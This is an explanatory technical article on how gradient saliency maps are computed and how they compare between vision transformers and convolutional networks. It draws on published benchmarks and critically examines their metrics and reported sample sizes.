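# Gradient saliency maps for comparing vision transformers with convolutional networks

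## How a gradient saliency map is computed

An image classifier is a function that takes the pixels of an image and returns a score for each class. A network trained on ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, usually has 1,000 classes, and its input is typically 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers. A gradient saliency map is a picture with the same height and width as the input. It shows how strongly a slight change in each pixel would change the network's score for one chosen class.

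The calculation only requires the network to be differentiable, so researchers can use it to compare networks with different architectures. For example, they can compare convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which apply the same small filters across the whole image, with vision transformers (ViTs), which cut the image into square patches and mix information between them.

A network's raw score for a class is the logit of that class. Logits can be any real numbers, positive or negative, and a final step called softmax turns them into probabilities:

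p_c = exp(z_c) / Σ_k exp(z_k)

Here z_c is the logit of class c, and the sum runs over all classes. The resulting probabilities are positive and add up to one. During training, an optimiser adjusts the network's weights to make the true class more probable, and it gets the direction of each adjustment from backpropagation. Backpropagation applies the chain rule from the output back through the layers to compute the derivative of one output number with respect to every quantity that went into it. Training uses the derivatives with respect to the weights, but to compute a saliency map, we keep the weights fixed and use the derivatives with respect to the pixels.

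### The formula and where it came from

Write F_c(x) for the score of class c on image x. The gradient map is

M = |∂F_c/∂x|

with one value for each pixel and colour channel, which a later step reduces to one value per pixel. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, arrived at it by way of a linear model. If the score were simply a weighted sum of the pixels, the size of each weight would measure how much its pixel mattered. A deep network is far from linear, but close to any given image a first-order Taylor expansion replaces it with a linear function, and the weights of that function are the derivatives ∂F_c/∂x at the image. Large values therefore mark the pixels that need to change least to move the score most. Simonyan and his co-authors expected such pixels to lie on the object.

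They relied on this expectation in the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge, where entrants had to draw a box around the object. They built a colour model of the foreground from pixels in the top 5% of the map and one of the background from pixels in the bottom 30%, then segmented the object with a standard algorithm. Their error was 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner, which was trained with location labels. So a CNN's gradients do carry information about where the object is, though the colour segmentation also contributed to the result.

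Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) introduced an earlier version of the idea in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*. They took the gradient of a class probability and called it an explanation vector. They kept the gradient's signs because the signs mattered in their main application, predicting whether chemical compounds cause mutations. The gradient was positive for nine of ten substructures known to cause mutations. Brocki and Chung (2022), in *Fidelity of Interpretability Methods and Perturbation Artifacts in Neural Networks*, credit both papers with what they call the vanilla gradient, a name still in use. The formula is also still used unchanged. For example, it is the first of the 13 methods that Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, ran on eight networks, including both CNNs and transformers.

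### From an image to a map

The first step is to choose the class. *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?* (Gu, Tresp and Qin, 2021) compares the two architectures using maps for the class the network predicts. When the network misclassifies an image, the predicted class and the true class give different maps, so a map is incomplete unless its class is named.

Next comes a forward pass, which computes the score and stores the intermediate values of every layer. The backward pass starts from the chosen score, with a derivative of 1 for that class and 0 for the others, and works towards the pixels. Each type of layer has its own rule, and Simonyan and colleagues spell out the ones for CNNs:

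- At a convolution, convolve the incoming gradient with the flipped filter.
- At a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative values with zero, let the gradient through where the unit's input was positive and set it to zero elsewhere.
- At a max-pooling layer, which keeps only the largest value of each neighbourhood, send the gradient to the position that held the maximum.

One forward and one backward pass give all 150,528 derivatives, however many pixels the image has.

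The sign of each derivative shows whether raising the input value would raise or lower the score. Taking absolute values discards the sign and keeps only the strength of the effect. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, left the absolute gradient out of their comparison because it cannot separate evidence for a class from evidence against it. However, *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) reports that gradient methods consistently depend on absolute values to do well in its tests, and uses absolute values only for those methods.

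The three colour channels must then be combined into one number per pixel, and published maps do this in different ways. For example, a pixel might have derivatives of 0.2 for red, −0.5 for green and 0.1 for blue.

| Rule | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of absolute values | 0.2 + 0.5 + 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Maximum of absolute values | largest of 0.2, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Absolute value of the sum | size of 0.2 − 0.5 + 0.1 | 0.2 |

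Each value corresponds to a different way of changing the pixel. If every channel may move up or down by a small amount ε, the score can change by at most 0.8ε, to first order. If only one channel may move, the limit is 0.5ε. If all three must move in the same direction by the same amount, making the pixel lighter or darker, the change is 0.2ε. Simonyan and colleagues took the maximum, whereas Gu and colleagues took the sum of absolute values.

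The choice of rule can change how pixels rank. A pixel with derivatives 0.5, 0 and 0 ranks above one with 0.3, 0.3 and 0.3 under the maximum rule, but below it under the sum rule, where the totals are 0.5 and 0.9. The sum is at most three times the maximum at any pixel, so the broad shape of a map usually stays the same, though precise percentages may change. The third rule is riskier because channels with opposite signs cancel, so a pixel to which the score is very sensitive can appear black.

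The last step scales the values to shades of grey, usually by dividing by the largest value in the map. The scaled maps show where each network is most sensitive, but not which network is more sensitive overall. Multiplying or dividing every value by the same constant does not change the gradient share, the percentage of a map's total that lies inside a given region, because the constant cancels out.

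### Logit or probability

The score in the formula can be a class's logit or its probability. Both rank the classes in the same order, but their gradients differ, and the difference grows as the network becomes more confident.

Differentiating softmax gives ∂p_c/∂z_c = p_c(1 − p_c) for the class itself and ∂p_c/∂z_k = −p_c p_k for every other class k. Putting these into the chain rule and collecting terms gives

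∂p_c/∂x = p_c Σ_(k≠c) p_k (∂z_c/∂x − ∂z_k/∂x)

In *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, Lerma and Lucas (2023) derive an equivalent expression. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) proves the same identity for the heat maps of Grad-CAM, a method that weights a layer's feature maps by gradients.

Because the probabilities of the other classes add up to 1 − p_c, the gradient of the probability can be no larger than p_c(1 − p_c) times the largest difference between logit gradients. That factor is 0.25 when p_c is 0.5, 0.09 when p_c is 0.9, and 0.0099 when p_c is 0.99. As p_c approaches 1, the gradient of the probability goes to zero at every pixel unless the logit gradients grow without limit. The gradient of the logit has no such factor, so it can stay large.

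Suppose that two networks classify the same photograph correctly, one with probability 0.7 and the other with 0.99, and that their logit gradients are identical. With two classes, the second network's probability map is about 21 times fainter (0.21 against 0.0099). Comparing the raw sizes would wrongly suggest that the second network is less sensitive to the image, when it is only more confident. Gradient shares avoid this error because the factor is the same for every pixel, but they don't remove every effect of the softmax. With many classes, the probability gradient depends on the differences between the chosen class's logit gradient and those of the other classes, weighted by the other classes' probabilities. Two networks that rank different classes second can therefore have different maps even after scaling. And if raw probability maps are added up over many images before taking shares,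 the images on which the network was least certain tend to dominate the total.

Switching to logits doesn't make raw gradient sizes comparable either. Doubling all the weights and biases of a network's last layer doubles every logit gradient. The top class stays the same but its probability rises, so in this case the more confident network has the stronger map.

Lerma and Lucas raise a more basic objection to logits. Adding the same quantity to the logits of all classes leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, but it changes the logit gradients if that quantity varies with the image. Two networks can therefore agree on every probability in the neighbourhood of an image and still have different logit maps. In their simplest case, an input raises all logits at the same rate K, so its logit gradient is K, which can be arbitrarily large, even though the input has no effect on any probability.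 They conclude that the probability is generally the better target, except for methods prone to vanishing gradients. The plain gradient, which is computed at a single point, seems to fall under this exception. Their argument is algebraic, and they don't present a pair of trained networks that differ in this way, so it is unclear how often the problem arises in practice.

The experimental evidence leans towards using logits rather than probabilities as the target. In *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions*, the scores of gradient methods varied considerably between the two, and logits gave better localisation. Simonyan and colleagues also used logits. For a related technique, which synthesises an image to maximise a class score, they explained that a class's probability can be raised just by lowering the scores of the other classes.

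Comparisons of networks have also used the log-probability and the training loss as targets. Zhang and Zhu (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, differentiated the log-probability. Itazuri, Fukuhara and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Adversarially Robust Models Look At?*, computed one map from the logit of the true class and another from the training loss. The usual cross-entropy loss equals minus the log-probability of the true class, so for that class the loss and the log-probability give the same absolute map. This map equals the absolute probability map divided by p_c, which is constant for a single image, so the loss, log-probability and probability maps are identical after scaling, while the logit map differs.

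| Work | Differentiated score | Sign and colour in the definition |
|---|---|---|
| Baehrens and colleagues | Class probability | Signed |
| Simonyan and colleagues | Logit | Absolute, maximum over channels |
| Zhang and Zhu | Log-probability | Signed |
| Itazuri and colleagues | Logit of the true class, or loss | Signed |
| Gu and colleagues | Score of the predicted class | Absolute, sum over channels |
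| Nishankar and colleagues | Class score | Absolute |

Gu and colleagues say which class they use for their map, but not whether its score is a logit or a probability. The choice matters less for the shares they report than it would for raw sizes, though it could still matter somewhat.

### The two architectures

The standard CNN in these comparisons is ResNet, which *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced. Its layers compute a correction, or residual, which the network adds to the layer's input. This made it possible to train networks of up to 152 layers. Most of the computation is convolution, in which a small filter slides across the image and returns a weighted sum of the values beneath it, with the same weights at every position. A 3 by 3 filter that moves one pixel at a time covers each interior pixel nine times, so the pixel's gradient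 is a sum over nine positions. Pooling layers merge neighbouring values, and the network combines information from distant parts of the image only after many layers.

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the ViT, which applies the transformer, a network designed for text, to images with as few changes as possible. The ViT divides the image into input patches. An image of 224 by 224 pixels with patches of 16 by 16 gives 14 rows of 14, or 196 patches. Each patch holds 768 colour values, and one learned matrix, the same for all patches, turns them into a vector called the patch embedding. The patches don't overlap, so a pixel can affect the score only through the embedding of its own patch. The network adds a learned vector for each position and puts one more vector, the class token, at the front of the sequence. The class token doesn't correspond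 to any part of the image, but it collects information from the patches across the layers, and the final classification depends on it alone.

The collecting happens in self-attention. From the 197 vectors a layer computes three matrices by learned linear maps: queries Q, keys K and values V. It then forms

A = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)

where d is the length of a query and the softmax runs along each row. The entries of A are the attention weights. Every row is positive and sums to one, and the layer's output, AV, replaces each vector by a weighted average of the values of all 197. Several such heads run in parallel, each with its own Q, K and V. A small network then processes each vector separately, and both steps add their results to their inputs, as in a ResNet.

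Self-attention differs from convolution in two ways that affect gradients. Any patch can influence any other from the first layer on, whereas in a CNN, according to Dosovitskiy and colleagues, locality is built into every layer. The attention weights also depend on the image, so the layer's gradient includes an extra term, which is absent in a convolution because its weights are fixed.

Dosovitskiy and his co-authors found that ViTs trained only on ImageNet were a few percentage points less accurate than ResNets of similar size, and matched or beat them only after pre-training on 14 to 300 million images. DeiT, a later version with a better training recipe, closes most of that gap with ImageNet alone, so controlled comparisons with a ResNet usually use DeiT instead of the original ViT.

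### Attention rollout

Since a transformer already contains a table of weights between patches, it is tempting to skip the gradient and display the weights. With one layer this would be straightforward. In deeper layers, however, each vector is already a mixture of many patches, so a weight on the vector at position j is not a weight on patch j. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout as a remedy, originally for text. It multiplies the attention weights through the layers:

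R_L = ½(A_L + I) R_(L−1), with R_0 = I

A_L is the matrix of attention weights in layer L, averaged over heads. The identity matrix I stands for the residual connection, which carries each vector forward unchanged, and the factor ½ makes the rows sum to one again. The map is the class token's row of the final R, without its first entry.

A small example with a class token and two patches shows what the multiplication does. In layer 1, the class token attends only to itself, while patch 1 gives a weight of 0.2 to itself and 0.8 to patch 2. In layer 2, the class token attends only to patch 1, so the last layer's weights alone would give patch 2 a score of zero. Averaging each layer's weights with the identity matrix changes patch 1's row in layer 1 to 0.6 for itself and 0.4 for patch 2, and the class token's row in layer 2 to 0.5 for itself and 0.5 for patch 1. Multiplying the two layers gives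 the class token a weight of 0.5 on itself, 0.3 on patch 1 and 0.2 on patch 2. Patch 2 receives some weight because patch 1 took in much of its information in layer 1.

Rollout ignores the values V, the small network after each self-attention step, and the final classifier. Abnar and Zuidema urge caution because of its simplifying assumptions, and *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) treats the result as a description of propagation under the rollout approximation, not of what happens to the network's internal vectors. Because rollout doesn't use the classifier, it produces the same map for every class, a limitation that *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) also notes. The map has one value per patch, 196 in all, compared with 50,176 in a gradient map.

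Rollout and gradients do not reliably agree either. In a small text transformer that predicted whether a verb should be singular or plural, Abnar and Zuidema found a mean rank correlation of 0.54 between last-layer rollout and input gradients, compared with 0.46 for the raw attention weights. In a sentiment classifier, the correlation for rollout was 0.13. These figures come from text models and may not carry over to images, but they are reason enough not to treat one kind of map as a substitute for the other.

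Rollout cannot be computed for a CNN, because a CNN has no A_L to put into the formula. Writing the convolution weights as large matrices and multiplying those instead would not help. The weights are the same for every image, so the resulting map would be too, and it could not explain a particular classification. Rollout also cannot be applied to many newer transformers. Nishankar and colleagues could use it on only one of their seven ViT variants, because the other six have no single matrix of weights between the class token and all patches. Comparing a ResNet with a ViT therefore requires another method, which is why gradient maps came to be used.

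### What "model-agnostic" covers

Gu and colleagues chose the gradient map because it is, in their word, "model-agnostic", and because it was unclear how well saliency methods designed for CNNs would carry over to transformers. Many people use "model-agnostic" for black-box methods, which need only the network's inputs and outputs. Occlusion, for example, covers part of the image with a grey square, runs the network again and records how far the score drops. A gradient map is independent of the architecture, but it isn't a black-box method, because it needs the network's weights and intermediate values, or at least an interface that returns gradients.

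*Interpreting Deep Learning Models with Marginal Attribution by Conditioning on Quantiles* (2021) uses "model-agnostic" in the same loose sense as Gu and his co-authors, since its section on gradient-based model-agnostic tools requires differentiability. Baehrens and colleagues show what the stricter sense would require. Some of their classifiers returned only a label, with no probability to differentiate, so they trained a second, smooth classifier to imitate the first one's labels and differentiated that instead. On a task of telling handwritten twos from eights, the two classifiers disagreed on only 2% of test images. Even so, the gradient is that of the imitation, and two classifiers that assign the same labels get the same explanation even if they work differently inside, which would make the method a poor basis for comparing architectures.

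Computing a saliency map from gradients is faster than covering pixels one at a time, which takes 50,176 forward passes for a 224 by 224 image. Ancona and colleagues cite running times of up to hours per image for methods of this kind. The same gradient formula applies to vision transformers and convolutional networks, but the maps may not be equally good because the two networks compute different functions.

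### Sensitivity is not contribution

The gradient measures how fast the score changes when a pixel moves slightly from its present value, so a bright pixel is not necessarily one that the classification rests on. Ancona and colleagues call this kind of measure local attribution and distinguish it from global attribution, which measures a feature's effect compared with a baseline such as its absence. Their example is a model that predicts future capital from two investments, C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so the prediction is far more sensitive to the second investment. But if 1,000 goes into the first and 10 into the second, the first contributes 1,050 of the total and the second 100. Both results are correct, but the gradient is useful for deciding where to put the next pound, not for working out where the money came from.

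In a non-linear function, an input can have a gradient of zero and still contribute to the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input grows and then stays flat. On the flat part the gradient is zero, although the input is the only reason the output is 1 and not 0. Similarly, if a dog's face is so clear that slight changes to it no longer affect an image classifier's score, the face may be dark in the map even if the network depends on it. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) found a milder mismatch for linear features in a simulated regression, where the plain gradient gave a linear feature a value of about one regardless of its actual effect on the particular prediction. Averaging the gradient over noisy copies of the input, a technique called SmoothGrad,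 made the values steadier, but they still did not measure the feature's contribution.

A bright region in the background means that small changes there would change the score. It doesn't mean that the existing background has raised the score, or that covering it would change the predicted class. Covering a region is a large change, and the linear approximation behind the map holds only near the original image. How near depends on the network and the image, and can't be determined from the map.

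## How gradient maps score on eight networks

In an August 2026 preprint, Nishankar and colleagues tested whether explanation methods that work on CNNs also work on transformers. They ran 13 methods on eight pretrained networks. Six use the gradient with respect to the pixels, two weight internal feature maps by gradients, two use attention weights, and three, including occlusion, cover parts of the image. The images come from ImageNet-S, an extension of ImageNet with masks that mark the object's exact outline. Each map explains the network's predicted class. Before scoring a map, the team took its absolute values and rescaled them to between 0 and 1.

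ResNet-50 is the only CNN among the eight, and ViT-B/16 is the original ViT. The other six are later transformers that change self-attention or mix it with convolution:

- Swin-B computes self-attention inside small windows, whose borders shift from layer to layer.
- PVT-v2 shrinks the grid of keys and values before computing self-attention.
- MaxViT-S alternates between local blocks and a sparse grid that spans the whole image.
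- MobileViT-v2 is a hybrid of convolution and self-attention.
- EfficientViT, in two sizes called B1 and B2, replaces the softmax in self-attention with a cheaper linear formula.

### What the scores measure

For the Pointing Game, the team drew the smallest upright rectangle that enclosed each mask and counted a hit when the brightest pixel of the map fell inside the rectangle. The score is the fraction of images with a hit. The rectangles cover 59% of the image on average, so a random point scores about 0.6.

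A second score is the fraction of the whole map's total that lies inside the mask, the exact outline of the object. For a gradient map, this is the object's gradient share. The masks cover 18% of the image on average, so a map with no information about the object scores 0.18. Nishankar and his co-authors prefer this score because the Pointing Game is too easy. On Swin-B, for example, one method reached a perfect 1.00 in the Pointing Game with maps that had only 51% of their total on the object.

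Max-Sensitivity measures how steady a map is. The team changed each image slightly three times, recomputed the map each time and recorded the largest difference from the original map. Lower values mean steadier maps, but a steady map can still be useless. Attention rollout on ViT-B/16 has the best value, 0.090, because its maps are almost flat, but its brightest pixel falls inside the rectangle hardly more often than a random point does (0.64).

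These scores don't compare a map with a known correct answer. If a network is more sensitive to the grass than to the cow standing on it, an accurate gradient map will score badly on localisation. A low score can therefore mean that the gradients are noisy or that the network is sensitive to the background, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

### Plain gradients

The plain gradient map does clearly worse on ViT-B/16 than on ResNet-50 on all three measures.

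| Network | Pointing Game | Fraction inside the mask | Max-Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random map | about 0.6 | 0.18 | – |
| ResNet-50 | 0.82 | 0.44 | 0.770 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.65 | 0.30 | 2.692 |
| Swin-B | 0.62 | 0.29 | 1.240 |
| PVT-v2 | 0.62 | 0.32 | 0.892 |
| MaxViT-S | 0.58 | 0.28 | 1.123 |
| MobileViT-v2 | 0.90 | 0.46 | 0.804 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.86 | 0.43 | 0.787 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.930 |

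In the Pointing Game, ViT-B/16 is barely above chance, and Swin-B, PVT-v2 and MaxViT-S are at chance. The maps of these four networks still carry information about where the object is, because the object covers 18% of the image but contains 28% to 32% of the total gradient. The Pointing Game uses only the brightest pixel, so a few stray bright spots can lower the score even when the gradient is stronger on the object on average. In ResNet-50, an average pixel on the object has roughly 3.6 times the gradient of an average pixel off it, compared with about twice in ViT-B/16.

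The sparseness scores fit this explanation. Sparseness measures how unevenly a map's total is distributed over its pixels, and it is 0.640 for the ViT and 0.461 for ResNet-50. The ViT's map concentrates more of its total in fewer pixels, and these pixels are less often on the object. The patches and the self-attention may both contribute to this, but the benchmark doesn't separate their effects.

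MobileViT-v2 scores slightly better than ResNet-50 on localisation, and EfficientViT-B1 is about level with it, so the results don't divide neatly into CNNs and transformers. PVT-v2, MobileViT-v2 and both EfficientViTs are also close to ResNet-50 on stability, so the very high value of 2.692 is specific to the plain ViT. MaxViT contains convolutions but has the lowest localisation scores in the table, so convolutions alone don't explain why other hybrid networks score well.

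### SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM

Several methods try to improve on the plain gradient. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over N noisy copies of the image:

M = (1/N) Σ_i ∂F_c/∂x evaluated at x + noise_i

The average uses signed gradients, so components that change sign between copies cancel, while those that keep their sign remain. The result describes the average sensitivity in a small neighbourhood of the image rather than at a single point.

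Integrated Gradients also averages gradients, but along a straight line from a baseline image x′, often a black one, to the actual image:

M = (x − x′) × ∫₀¹ ∂F_c/∂x evaluated at x′ + α(x − x′) dα

Multiplying by x − x′ turns a sensitivity into a contribution relative to the baseline. A pixel with the same value in the input and the baseline gets zero, however sensitive the score is to it.

Grad-CAM doesn't go back to the pixels at all. It takes the feature maps A^k of a late layer, averages the gradient of the class score over all positions of each feature map to get a weight α_k, and adds up the weighted maps:

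M = ReLU(Σ_k α_k A^k)

The result is a coarse grid, which the software enlarges to the size of the image. In a ViT, only the class token reaches the classifier, so the patch vectors that leave the last block have a gradient of zero. Nishankar and his co-authors therefore used the vectors at the start of the last block.

| Method | Pointing Game, ResNet-50 / ViT-B/16 | Fraction inside the mask, ResNet-50 / ViT-B/16 | Max-Sensitivity, ResNet-50 / ViT-B/16 |
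|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.82 / 0.65 | 0.44 / 0.30 | 0.770 / 2.692 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.97 / 0.85 | 0.46 / 0.40 | 0.242 / 0.699 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.92 / 0.64 | not computed | 0.887 / 1.110 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.98 / 0.93 | 0.58 / 0.56 | 0.273 / 1.939 |

SmoothGrad reduces the gap between the ViT and ResNet-50 in the fraction inside the mask from 0.14 to 0.06. In the Pointing Game the gap shrinks only from 0.17 to 0.12, though ResNet-50 is then so near the maximum that it has little room to improve. Both networks' maps become much steadier, but the ViT's Max-Sensitivity is still 2.9 times ResNet-50's, compared with 3.5 times for the plain gradient. A smoothed map of the ViT is roughly as good as an unsmoothed map of ResNet-50. PVT-v2 gains even more than the ViT, going from 0.62 to 0.92 in the Pointing Game.

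This suggests that a good part of the ViT's disadvantage is noise that varies over very short distances in the image. If the ViT were instead more sensitive to the background, averaging over noisy copies of the image should help it less. The evidence isn't conclusive, because smoothing also changes what the map measures.

Integrated Gradients raises ResNet-50's Pointing Game score to 0.92 but leaves the ViT's at 0.64. Grad-CAM almost closes this localisation gap. Its stability score for the ViT is hard to interpret, because a rerun on 100 images with different code and slightly different settings gave a mean of 0.27, compared with 1.939 in the main table. On EfficientViT-B2, only 27% of the Grad-CAM map lies on the object, compared with 38% of the plain gradient map.

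In *Shared Interest...Sometimes*, Morrison, Mehra and Perer also found that scores depend on the method. They compared maps with masks of the regions that people had marked as important in 100 ImageNet photographs, and scored each map by dividing its overlap with the mask by the total area the two cover. With XRAI, which adds up pixel-level gradient attributions over regions of the image, the CNNs ResNet-101 and EfficientNet scored 0.197 and 0.221, while the transformers Swin and CaiT scored 0.079 and 0.082. With Grad-CAM, Swin had the highest score of the four (0.264) and CaiT the lowest (0.101). In both studies the CNNs' advantage is clearest for methods that follow the gradient all the way back to the pixels, so a comparison of architectures based on one kind of map may not hold for another.

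### Whether a method's ranking carries over

Nishankar and colleagues tested whether the best method for one network, such as a CNN, is a safe choice for another, such as a transformer. They ranked the methods by Pointing Game score on each network and calculated the rank correlation for every pair of networks. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. The average was 0.35, with a 95% interval from 0.21 to 0.48, so a method's rank on one network only weakly predicts its rank on another.

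Much of the change in the methods' ranking between networks comes from Grad-CAM and its variant Grad-CAM++, which depend on the feature maps of a late layer. The rank correlation calculated from the printed scores is 0.48 between ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, and 0.17 between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2. Without those two methods, the correlations rise to 0.65 and 0.87. These figures are rough because only nine methods remain, but they suggest that the order of those nine is more consistent between networks than the average correlation implies.

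Rankings also don't measure absolute quality. The plain gradient ties for last among the 11 methods on ResNet-50 and ranks eighth on ViT-B/16, yet its score drops from 0.82 to 0.65. Because a method can keep its rank while its maps get much worse, it is worth checking the maps on each new network.

The choice between the plain gradient and SmoothGrad is easier, because SmoothGrad's advantage in the Pointing Game is one of the few differences between methods that the paper's statistical tests confirmed across all eight networks.

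### Network size, training and sample size

The eight networks range from about 9 million to 88 million parameters. The authors say that their design can't separate architecture from size, so they draw conclusions only about the direction of the failures. Even the two EfficientViTs, which share an architecture but differ in size, have Pointing Game scores of 0.86 and 0.66 for the plain gradient, a larger gap than the one between ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16.

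The team also did not control for training, because it used publicly available networks as they were. Zhang and Zhu had already shown that training can change gradient maps even when the architecture stays fixed. They trained one copy of a small ResNet normally and another on adversarial examples, which are images altered to cause errors. The adversarially trained copy had sparser, less noisy maps that followed the outlines of objects. If a ResNet and a ViT were trained differently, a difference between their maps could therefore come partly from the training.

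The evidence for the stability scores is weak. Three random changes per image sample very few of the possible directions, so they probably miss the worst ones. The team also used a single random seed for everything. A few extreme images can dominate an average: in a rerun of Grad-CAM++ on EfficientViT-B1, one image pushed the mean to 276 while the median was 0.71. The rerun didn't include the plain gradient, so we don't know whether its score of 2.692 on the ViT describes a typical photograph or a few very bad ones. The timings also look odd, because SmoothGrad needs several gradients but took 20.9 milliseconds on average, while the plain gradient took 31.9.

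There is also some doubt that the preprint used 1,000 images throughout, as it reports. For the five networks from PVT-v2 to EfficientViT-B2, 53 of the 55 Pointing Game scores are multiples of 0.02. A sample of 50 images can give only multiples of 0.02, whereas with 1,000 images about half of the rounded scores should be odd hundredths. With only 50 images, chance would typically shift a score of 0.62 by about 0.07 in either direction, and the gap between the two EfficientViTs would be much less certain. The scores for ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 don't follow this pattern. Their gap of 0.17 would be far outside chance with 1,000 images and hard to attribute to chance even with 100.

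*HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026) seems at first to confirm these results. It proposes a new explanation method for transformers and compares it with older ones on ten networks, eight of which are also in the benchmark. On each of those eight, the plain gradient has exactly the same Pointing Game score in both papers. Of the 90 scores that both papers report, 82 agree to two decimal places.

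This isn't independent confirmation, because the September paper's four authors all worked on the August benchmark too. *HiLRP* reports using 100 images for its comparison and preparing the input as each network expects, whereas the benchmark reports using 1,000 images and one standard preparation for all networks. Such different runs would be very unlikely to agree so closely, so both tables probably draw on the same runs. If so, at least one of the descriptions is wrong for the shared scores. The preparation matters because, according to *HiLRP*, using the wrong one can severely reduce a network's accuracy and make its maps invalid.

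The September paper adds two networks that are more informative. ConvNeXt-B, a CNN with a modernised design, scores 0.73 with the plain gradient, closer to ViT-B/16 than to ResNet-50. DeiT-B, which has essentially the same architecture as ViT-B/16 but was trained differently, scores 0.54. With 100 images, these differences could be partly due to chance, but they are a reason not to treat 0.82 as typical of all CNNs or 0.65 as typical of all ViTs.

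### Faithfulness scores

Localisation metrics compare a map with the object's location, but a map is supposed to describe the network. Faithfulness metrics are meant to test this directly by changing pixels and checking whether the output changes most for the pixels that are brightest in the map.

The benchmark's main version is Faithfulness Correlation. The software replaces a random set of 224 pixels, records the change in the network's output and adds up the map's values over the same pixels. It does this 20 times per image and calculates the correlation between the output changes and the sums. The average correlations for all methods and networks lie between −0.072 and 0.085, and a statistical test found no significant difference between the methods (p = 0.57).

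The near-zero averages are unsurprising, because a set of 224 pixels is less than half a per cent of the image and replacing it will often change the output very little. The correlation between 20 pairs of unrelated numbers has a standard deviation of about 0.23, and Nishankar and colleagues found a spread of 0.22 to 0.25 between images. For a single image, the metric therefore behaves almost exactly as it would with random numbers. *HiLRP* attributes the problem to the networks' robustness to missing regions, but the averages are close to zero for ResNet-50 as well.

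A related metric, Faithfulness Estimate, removes 448 pixels at a time. The plain gradient scores 0.138 on ResNet-50 and −0.050 on ViT-B/16, which matches the localisation results, but it scores 0.307 on MaxViT-S, the network with the worst localisation. This metric did not clearly separate the methods either, after correction for testing five metrics.

Even with better settings, the result would still depend on what replaces the missing pixels. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) tested more than 15 methods on a ResNet-50 with the Deletion metric, which removes pixels starting with the brightest on the saliency map and gives a better score the faster the output falls. The ranking of the methods changed with the replacement, and it was similarly unstable on a ViT. They also proved that this can happen in a linear model, where the best methods include Integrated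 Gradients and occlusion if zeros replace the pixels, but are the plain gradient and SmoothGrad if uniform noise is added instead.

A gradient map is at a disadvantage in a test that sets pixels to zero, because the test measures each pixel's contribution to the score, while the gradient measures the score's sensitivity to the pixel. For example, if a model's score is 2x₁ + x₂, with x₁ = 0.1 and x₂ = 0.9, setting x₁ to zero lowers the score by 0.2 and setting x₂ to zero lowers it by 0.9, so x₂ appears more important. Adding noise tests sensitivity instead. Adding 0.5 to x₁ raises the score by 1, and adding 0.5 to x₂ raises it by 0.5, so x₁ appears more important, as it does in the gradient.

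Picard and colleagues found that the Insertion metric, which starts with all of an image's original pixels removed and puts them back, gives more stable rankings. However, 80% of a method's Insertion score comes from images that are, for the network, very unlike normal photographs, so the stability doesn't make the metric reliable.

### Why COSE favours transformers

*COSE* (Daroya, Sun and Maji, 2023) concludes that most explanation methods work better on transformers than on CNNs, the opposite of the benchmark's conclusion. It compares ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt with ViT-B/16 and Swin-T on five image collections, including birds, flowers and satellite pictures. It tests seven methods, including SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM, but not the plain gradient.

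Their metric combines two properties, and both use the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is close to 1 when two pictures are alike. Consistency is the average similarity between the maps of an image before and after a change that leaves the prediction the same, such as a flip or a change in brightness. For flips and other movements, the software first moves the map back. Sensitivity is the average of 1 − SSIM when the prediction does change, either because of a change to the image or because the map comes from an earlier stage of the network's training. COSE is the harmonic mean of the two:

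COSE = 2 × consistency × sensitivity / (consistency + sensitivity)

SmoothGrad's printed scores, averaged over the five collections, are 61.3% for ViT-B/16, 59.0% for Swin-T, 56.5% for ConvNeXt and 53.7% for ResNet-50. The ViT scores highest and ResNet-50 lowest, but in the 2026 benchmark ResNet-50 beats the ViT with SmoothGrad on all three measures in the table.

The disagreement arises mainly because COSE does not account for where the object is. A map that highlights the same patch of background while the prediction stays the same, and changes when the prediction changes, can score very well on COSE but would fail both of the benchmark's localisation tests.

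COSE rewards maps for changing when the prediction changes, whereas Max-Sensitivity counts only the change after small disturbances, and always as a fault. Daroya and colleagues report that transformers had higher sensitivity for almost every dataset and method, while the overall difference in consistency was negligible. Transformers therefore lead on COSE mostly because their maps change more when the prediction changes. For example, a network with a consistency of 0.60 and a sensitivity of 0.50 would have a COSE score of 0.55. A network with a consistency of 0.55 and a sensitivity of 0.70 would score higher, at 0.62, although its maps are less consistent.

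A completely random map would have a COSE score close to zero, because COSE is the harmonic mean of sensitivity and consistency, and a random map would have high sensitivity but almost no consistency. The result is reasonable evidence that transformer maps follow changes in the prediction at least as well as CNN maps do, but it doesn't show that they localise objects better.

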